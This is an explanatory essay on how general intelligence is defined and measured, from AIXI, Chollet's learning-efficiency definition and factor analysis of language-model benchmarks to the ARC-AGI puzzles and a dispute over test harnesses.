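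AIXI has the highest possible score, but not a perfect one, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. AIXI also starts with no knowledge of Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you wouldn't want to be a passenger in a car it was driving. Google's self-driving system starts out knowing about roads, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

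### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", which can be any of infinitely many universal computers.

They note that the choice of machine hardly affects $K$ itself, because switching machines adds at most the length of a program that translates between them. But the weights are powers of two, so a translator of only 30 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of about a billion.

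This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments and two reference machines differ on which is simplest.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| First machine: complexity (weight) | 1 bit (1/2) | 2 bits (1/4) | 3 bits (1/8) | A 0.525, B 0.4875 |
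| Second machine: complexity (weight) | 3 bits (1/8) | 2 bits (1/4) | 1 bit (1/2) | A 0.2625, B 0.7125 |

Neither agent has changed, but A is more intelligent on the first machine and B on the second. The real measure includes infinitely many environments, so this toy example shows only that such reversals are possible. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this possibility in 2007. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, but they had no proof.

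*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly AIXI can behave when the reference machine is poorly chosen. Leike and Hutter start from any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, and so a very large weight. With that machine, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. It never learns whether departing would really end its rewards, because its observations while following the policy are the same either way.

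An AIXI built on a bad machine can score almost as low as possible on the original measure, and on some machines an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Pure prediction doesn't have this problem, because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. Changing the machine then adds only a limited number of mistakes.

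Nobody would choose such a machine on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred set of machines from how easily each can simulate the others, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to pick the standard. This test may not even exclude the bad machines. If AIXI is to follow the policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the bad machine needs a translator of only ten bits to run the standard machine's programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on the policy, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

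The theorems don't show that sensible machines would give conflicting results for the agents people actually build. But a claim that the results would be consistent needs its own argument, and so far nobody has defined "sensible".

### No free lunch

Some people think that mathematics rules out general intelligence. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 for search problems. In these problems, a method looks for a good value of an unknown function by checking its values one at a time. All methods that never check the same place twice do equally well on average over all possible functions, with each function counted equally.

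Three boxes are enough to check this. Each contains either "true" or "false", so there are eight possible arrangements, and the aim is to find a "true". Whatever order you choose, you find a "true" in the first box you open in four arrangements, not until the second in two, and not until the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no "true".

A similar result holds for learning, where a learner opens the first two boxes and predicts the third. One learner expects patterns to continue, so if the first two boxes match, it predicts that the third will match them. A contrary learner predicts that it won't. If the first two boxes differ, both guess "true". Each learner is right in exactly four of the eight arrangements.

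If instead "all true" and "all false" each have a probability of one quarter, and the other six arrangements share the remaining half equally, the learner that expects patterns is right two-thirds of the time and the contrary learner one-third. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it covers only the case where all functions are weighted equally.

Legg and Hutter answer critics who cite the theorem against them by noting that their measure does not weight environments equally. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues still use the theorem to dismiss any definition of AGI that covers everything computable.

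The real world does not look like an equal draw from all possible problems. With 100 boxes there are $2^{100}$ arrangements, but fewer than $2^{90}$ programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one arrangement in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of its contents. Nearly all the rest look like coin flips. If every arrangement were equally likely, opening 99 boxes would not help you predict the last one. In a world like that, nobody could learn from experience. Children could not pick up a language from a sample of its sentences, and yesterday's meals would be no guide to what is edible today.

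The argument would also rule out general intelligence in people, because a competent adult does no better than random guessing when performance is averaged equally over all functions to be learned. By the same reasoning, an adult would be no more generally intelligent than a pocket calculator.

The theorem does rule out a learner that outperforms others without assuming anything about the problems it will face. A defender of general intelligence therefore has to claim that the problems people care about share enough structure for one set of assumptions to work for most of them. The world has patterns, but that doesn't establish this claim, since predicting how proteins fold and calming an angry customer may have very little in common. Whether one system can be good at both is an empirical question.

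### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can produce skill with unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge. It defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", which is roughly the skill gained per unit of prior knowledge and experience. The calculation also accounts for how far new situations differ from those the system has met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) writes the definition as a ratio of learning speed to experience, knowledge and built-in structure.

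Suppose two programs reach the same skill level at a new board game, one after a hundred games and the other after a million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. If its programmers had given it a book of good openings, the definition would rate it lower for the same performance.

Legg and Hutter's measure also gives some credit for learning quickly, since an agent that learns sooner usually collects more reward. But they deliberately leave out the resources an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. The rat is not a direct counterexample to Chollet's definition, which penalises knowledge and experience rather than brain size. But it illustrates the choice between judging a system only by what it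 achieves and also taking into account what it was given to work with.

For forecasts about power, achievement often matters more than learning efficiency. A firm that can afford to train its system on a million practice games may not care that a child would need only fifty to play as well. Efficiency becomes decisive when nobody can practise in advance, as in a new kind of war or an unexplored field of science.

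*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. In practice, it is also hard to say how many bits of prior knowledge a newborn has, or a language model trained on much of the internet. Chollet's formal version measures information by the length of programs, so it again relies on an uncomputable quantity and depends on the choice of reference machine. His ARC puzzles are an attempt at a usable test.

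Chollet defines intelligence relative to a scope of tasks, and he recommends the human scope, with starting knowledge similar to people's. A system that is more intelligent by this definition is not necessarily more generally intelligent, contrary to the inference in the 2022 paper, because the result depends on the scope. A program that could learn every board game very efficiently but nothing else would score very highly over the scope of board games and badly over a wider one.

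### AGI relative to a distribution of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. To count as AGI, an agent must also satisfy nine axioms, including breadth (success on most tasks drawn from the distribution), learning from earlier tasks, robustness to small changes, and realistic confidence in its own success. Majumdar claims to prove that AGI is relative, fragile and impossible to certify, but the proofs do not support all of these claims.

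To show that AGI is relative, Majumdar takes an agent that is good at one task and bad at another, and compares a world that contains only the good task with a world that contains only the bad one. The agent can count as AGI in the first world but not in the second. This is correct about breadth, but it follows almost immediately from including the distribution in the definition. It also reveals a weakness in the breadth axiom, which is supposed to exclude systems with a single talent but admits a chess program in a world consisting only of chess.

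The fragility claim is that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition permits. If the permitted rate is 5 per cent, the proof moves more than 5 per cent of the probability onto a task that the agent fails. An arbitrarily small change can destroy generality only if the agent is already at that limit. An agent that fails 1 per cent of tasks would still satisfy the breadth axiom after any shift of less than four percentage points.

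A theorem on robustness has a similar fault. It states that the robustness axiom fails if some alteration harms performance on any nonzero fraction of tasks. The last step of the proof works only if the axiom tolerates no failures. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, an alteration that harms performance on 1 per cent of tasks does not violate the axiom.

The most ambitious claim is that no computable procedure can correctly certify which agents are AGI, so no agent can certify itself. Majumdar relies on Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem depends on programs that may run for ever, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. Given a thousand tasks, each with a time limit, a tester can run the agent on all of them and work out its score. If the agent makes random choices, the tester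 can in principle go through every possible sequence of them, because there are finitely many. The claim is therefore false for a finite list of tasks like this. It might hold for some infinite families of tasks, but that would need a different proof.

Majumdar infers that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on such certificates. Even if the certificates were impossible, an AI system designing its successor would need only good evidence that the successor does better at the tasks that matter, which is all that human engineers have when they release a new model.

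Majumdar also calls AGI timelines category errors. This criticism is fair when forecasters don't specify which tasks count, but it is much weaker against a question as detailed as the Forecasting Research Institute's.

### How much the weighting matters

Generality can be defined exactly in mathematics, but only relative to a chosen weighting of tasks. Legg and Hutter set the weighting through a reference machine, Chollet through a scope, and Majumdar through a distribution. Weighting all functions equally is also a choice, and a very strange one. The right weighting for a forecast depends on what the forecast is about, so no theorem determines it.

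If one agent is better than another at every task on a list, it scores higher however the tasks are weighted. No agent can be better than another in every computable environment, because Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent, some environment rewards it and punishes a given rival. But one agent can be better than another at every task people care about, and something close to this is common. For example, a chess program outscores an adult only if chess has nearly all the weight.

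How much the weights affect a ranking depends partly on the agents being ranked. If agents that do well at one task also tend to do well at the others, most reasonable weightings will give similar rankings, and a single number will lose little information. If different agents do well at different tasks, the number will mostly reflect the choices of whoever set the weights.

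## Ability tests and factor analysis, in people and in AI models

Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and this has held up across many tests and populations. Psychologists check it by giving a large group many tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and memory for digits, and calculating the correlation between each pair. A correlation is 1 if one score predicts the other perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if people who are good at one test tend to be bad at the other. Nearly all the correlations are positive. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation in people at about 0.45 to 0.50.

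Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities that would account for these correlations. Suppose that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.49. A single hidden quantity that has a correlation of 0.7 with each test would explain this, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. It would account for 49 per cent (again 0.7 squared) of the variance in the scores, a measure of how much people differ. The rest comes from narrower abilities and luck. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, so a computer finds the best fit. The factor common to all the tests is *g*, and in people it usually explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

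This result holds across different sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work in which psychologists extracted *g* from several independently built sets of tests and found correlations above 0.95 between the results. *g* also predicts success at school and at work. The pattern is real, but psychologists still disagree about its cause.

### What could cause the pattern

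The simplest explanation is that every test draws on a single capacity. Spearman suggested "mental energy", and later candidates include the speed of neural processing and a particular network in the brain.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation that needs no such capacity. Suppose a mind contains 100 small, independent elements, each of which works better in some people than in others, and every test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests then share about 25 elements, which gives a correlation of about 0.5, as in real data. Factor analysis of ten such tests would find a strong *g*, even though probably no element was used by all ten. Process overlap theory, a more recent account, also explains *g* by mental processes that different tests share.

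According to another theory, mutualism, abilities strengthen each other as a child develops. A child who reads well picks up more words and facts, which make other subjects easier. Abilities that were unrelated at birth can therefore be correlated by adulthood.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single thing in the mind that causes it. Thomson's theory and mutualism accept the pattern but deny the single cause. If there were one underlying capacity, engineers could "turn up" general intelligence by improving that capacity, and everything would improve with it. If there are many overlapping parts, they may have to improve a lot of them, although under mutualism some of the gains would spread to other parts.

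On any of these theories, *g* describes differences between people, not a quantity inside one mind. If psychologists tested a thousand identical copies of one person, the scores would differ only by luck and there would be no *g*, even though every copy was as clever as the original. If a drug gave everyone ten extra marks on every test, the correlations would stay the same. An IQ is a position within a population, with the average set at 100 and each standard deviation equal to 15 points. An IQ of 6,455, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom once imagined for a future AI, would be more than 420 standard deviations above average, far beyond anyone it could be compared with.

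### General factors in language models

To apply factor analysis to AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did this with 29 models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they found that three factors described the data better than one. The three factors explained 82 per cent of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict text. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models. Still, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which counts against a single ability.

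Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance, more than *g* does in people. They suggest this may be because models don't get tired or anxious, so their scores contain less noise, and because all 12 tests were verbal or mathematical and none tested spatial ability. They identified duplicates by name and size, so many of the 591 could still be variants of a few original models.

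The newest of these analyses, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), uses a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It covers 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each being one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Among those 96, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component, which is closely related to a first factor, explained 79.4 per cent of the variance. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work did not form a separate factor.

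Zhu also left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple linear method worked best, and with it three factors predicted the missing scores slightly better than one. A single factor did better with methods based on decision trees. A single number probably loses some information about these models, but not much. Zhu notes that Ruan and colleagues had already used principal components in 2024 to predict how well models would perform, including as agents.

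Other recent work mostly finds a dominant factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one across 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explains almost 70 per cent of the variance, with up to two more factors worth keeping. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a general factor in creativity tests, which remained after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability.

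Safety tests are an exception. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that one factor explained only 47 per cent of the variance and that the researchers needed three. Models that were strict about refusing requests did badly on a benchmark that rewards leniency. Testing language models therefore does not automatically produce positive correlations, which depend on the tests researchers choose.

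| Analysis | Models with usable scores | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 language tasks | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% by one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% by one |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% by one |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79% by one |
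| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% by one |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 47% by one, 77% by three |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the methods and the number of tests differ. Even if five tests had nothing in common, the first principal component would explain at least 20 per cent of the variance.

### Size, date and shared training

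A strong common factor could simply mean that some models are bigger and newer than others. Among children aged four to sixteen, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size are all positively correlated, because all three increase with age. Factor analysis of these data would find a general factor that includes shoe size. Language models are a similar population because, as Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything.

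A model's size and release date explain a good deal of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the general factor. In Zhu's, release date accounted for half. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The same adjustment lowered the share of Zhu's leading factor by about 15 percentage points, from 74.5 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. Zhu also describes a 2026 analysis by Kearns in which adjusting for scale lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average correlation between ability tests in people.

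So size and date do not fully explain the factor, but what remains need not be a single general ability. Developers train their models on much the same text, copy each other's methods and try to raise scores on the same benchmarks, and any of these could make scores rise together. The part that size does explain could still reflect general ability, though. If a bigger network is better at nearly everything, then size is one of the causes of broad competence, just as some property of the brain might be in people.

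Krakauer argues that specialised abilities are hidden beneath the general factor and that the factor is now weakening, but the evidence for this is thin. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But the benchmarks have nearly equal weight in that component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. If some are high, others have to be low. With five benchmarks, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not the models have specialised. The claim that the factor has weakened to 64 per cent in the most recent period is based on four models, and Krakauer calls such results provisional.

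### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, the research group, takes a common factor for granted and uses it to put models from different years on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. Its statistical model predicts a model's score on a benchmark with a formula of this kind:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the known scores. GPT-4 and a model released three years later may have few useful tests in common, because the old tests are too easy for the later model and the new ones are too hard for GPT-4. Models released in between took some of both, so Epoch can use their scores to compare GPT-4 with the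 later model.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, and neither would doubling them all and halving $a$. Saying that one model has twice the capability of another is therefore meaningless. Differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point difference should be as impressive at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

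The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, with an uncertainty range of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April, so it isn't clear which is better. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, a ratio that doesn't depend on the units used.

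The index is useful for measuring trends, but it can't show that general ability is a single thing, because Epoch assumed one dimension when it built the scale. Epoch says a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and a model that scores 155 overall can perform like a 160 in mathematics. Developers can also raise their models' scores by training for particular benchmarks.

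### Ten abilities and one score

Factor analysis cannot reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Researchers need an outside standard to find such gaps.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as the standard. To count as AGI, a system must be at least as good as that person in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of factor analysis. It has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow ones below those. One version, set out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily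 movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities and use ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total.

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
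| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Developers have since released much stronger models, so the total scores now matter less than how the scores vary across abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Most people can do the memory tasks, such as recalling the ending of a story they read yesterday, without effort. Developers work around the problem by feeding the model long records of earlier work, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "contortion" that hides the weakness. Learning from experience was still difficult for models in July 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game.

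The total depends on choices that no theory settles. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as two domains, whereas the list of 16 has one. If they had merged the two and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 61 per cent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes its domains from the same theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a system without a body could never score more than 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also let anyone grade a system by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. Aguilera Briones adds that they do not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

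The human standard is also higher than it sounds, because a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every domain, from calculus to the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many graduates would fall short, so a system could match them and still not be AGI by this definition.

### Averages and gaps

A system that scores 63 per cent in nine domains and zero in the tenth averages about 57 per cent, the same as GPT-5 or a system that scores 57 per cent in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that an average can hide a gap in one domain. They warn that an AI with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

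Some people have extreme gaps between their abilities. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Such gaps are normal in language models but rare in people, which is why psychologists can usually summarise a person's abilities in one number without losing much.

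Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average that penalises gaps. It belongs to a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The $s_i$ are the scores in $n$ domains. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of all the scores multiplied together. When $p$ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. In the example with nine scores of 63 per cent, the geometric mean is zero because a single score of zero makes the whole product zero. Fourati calculates the average for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results. GPT-5 gets 24 per cent on this measure and GPT-4 gets 7 per cent.

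Fourati's scores for GPT-5 have an ordinary average of 58 per cent, while Hendrycks and colleagues report 57. Fourati also replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 per cent in his results therefore depends on the number he chose, and nobody can measure memory precisely enough to say which number is right. With the scores in the table above, replacing the zero for memory with 1 per cent would give a geometric mean of about 39 per cent, and replacing it with a trillionth would give about 4 per cent.

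Fourati points out that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, but percentages from unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

The penalty may also be too harsh. Fourati's method would give a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth about 38 per cent, less than a system with 40 per cent in all ten. That ranking might be right for running a hospital ward, where a doctor has to remember yesterday's patients, but the system with nine perfect scores would be far more capable at proving theorems or finding flaws in software. The ordinary average suits work where strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, while work that needs every ability at once is better measured by the harsher averages.

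### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Maudlin's point that outputs can be evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine applies to test scores too. A vocabulary test is a good intelligence test for people partly because hardly anyone memorises a dictionary, so people who know rare words have usually worked out their meanings from reading. A model may know the same words because its developers trained it on billions of pages.

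Ilić and Gignac found that categories of human ability can fit AI models badly. They sorted their 12 tests into four human abilities and expected the models' scores to form the same four groups, but the analysis produced no interpretable solution. They had classed HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, as fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning, but at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading. Burnell and colleagues had classed HellaSwag as a test of knowledge. A benchmark's resemblance to a human test therefore doesn't establish which ability it measures in a model. Better tests might still reveal the human pattern, and Ilić and Gignac admit that their measures of reasoning were barely acceptable.

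Psychologists trust intelligence tests because the scores predict things outside the test, such as how well people do their jobs. There is less evidence of this kind for AI models. Zhu's test predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, and even the benchmarks that imitate paid work don't measure performance in an actual job. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

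Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have already learned in training. They cite a 2011 proposal by the psychologist Douglas Detterman, made after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Under his proposal, experts on human intelligence would write a completely new set of tests. At the harder of two levels, the engineers could not add data or algorithms after seeing the tests, so the machine would have to rely on what it already had, as people do.

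## Controlled tests of new problems and of common sense

Detterman's proposal guards against contamination, in which a model can answer a problem correctly by recall because the problem and its solution were in its training data.

Keeping the test questions secret doesn't fully prevent developers from preparing a model for them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could do this. The developer has a model invent and solve problems in the same style, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of these problems, few of the secret ones will be very different from everything in the training data.

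The foundation, which François Chollet co-founded and which publishes his ARC puzzles, believes this has happened to its first two sets, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence it quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one puzzle. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material, though we can't tell from this how much that training helped.

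Testers also have to control for hints in the format. If the goal in a game looks like a door, anyone who knows video games can head for it without working out the rules. A human baseline means little unless we know who took the test, whether they had practised and how many of them had to succeed. Cost matters because a system can sometimes score higher by making thousands of attempts, and the harness matters because programmers can build much of their own problem-solving into it.

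### Puzzles and games with unstated rules

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original set, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one more grid without a partner. Suppose the left-hand grid of the first pair shows a closed green loop on a black background, and the right-hand grid is the same except that the inside of the loop is yellow. The rule might be to colour the inside of anything green. The second pair has two loops, one with a gap, and only the inside of the unbroken loop turns yellow, so the rule is apparently to fill in closed loops. The last grid is larger and contains five loops, and the solver has to produce its partner with every cell correct.

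Solving the puzzles requires hardly any knowledge beyond the difference between inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising one solution doesn't help with the next. In a 2020 competition, the best of 913 teams solved only about 20 per cent of the secret puzzles, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, has rules with more steps than the original set. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the original. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that at least some of them could solve each one. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent. The competition winner was a far smaller model,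 so comparing the two scores exaggerates how fast the field moved. Even so, sixteen months after its release, the test had little room left to measure further progress.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and uses small video games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A good player presses a few keys to see what moves, forms a theory of the rules, guesses the goal and plans how to reach it, then revises the theory when something unexpected happens. In later levels, players must combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and 110 of the 135 are not public.

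The score for a level depends on the number of moves:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the number of moves the AI system made. The score is capped so that one very short solution can't distort the average. A system that needs 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent, so a total of 60 per cent does not mean the system completed 60 per cent of the games.

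When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. It dropped the games that did not meet this standard. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of that game's score, so a system could get 0.50 per cent by matching people on the first level of one game in thirteen and failing at everything else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares two slightly newer models' moves with their reasoning. These models did no better. They often identified what a key press did without finding the general rule, or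 mistook the game for one from their training data. They could also complete a level without learning what had worked.

These weaknesses did not last long.

| Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | ARC Prize's | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
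| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | With OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

### The dispute over the harness

A language model carries over from one turn to the next only what the harness supplies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between turns and condense the record when it gets too long (compaction).

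Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. The main problem in the Standard runs seems to have been that Astra did not retain what it had worked out.

OpenAI had already objected to the official conditions for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the harness discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early observations of each game. In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every paying developer.

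There is good reason to exclude custom harnesses, because a high score can evidently come from the work of the people who wrote them. A team at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but left it at 0 on yet another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists unverified results on the public games. A harness with as much built-in human knowledge as possible scores 95.3 per cent there, while an entry that adds memory and the ability to run code scores 5.2 per cent.

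Some harnesses instead add memory features that work for any task. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two results came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is the right figure for comparing companies' models, but the Standard harness seems too strict for a comparison with people, because nobody at the testing centre had to forget their reasoning after each move. The higher score is also useful for judging what Astra can do in practice, since customers get the memory features. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, though it believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness.

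With OpenAI's features, Astra at its maximum setting made fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure for longer. But the measure counts only moves made in the game, so a model can test a long plan in its reasoning without adding to its total. Astra also wrote itself notes in a compact notation, while the human players had no scratch pad. In a separate experiment that let it run code, it wrote programs for particular games, including a maze solver and a model of how guards patrolled.

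The best run also cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

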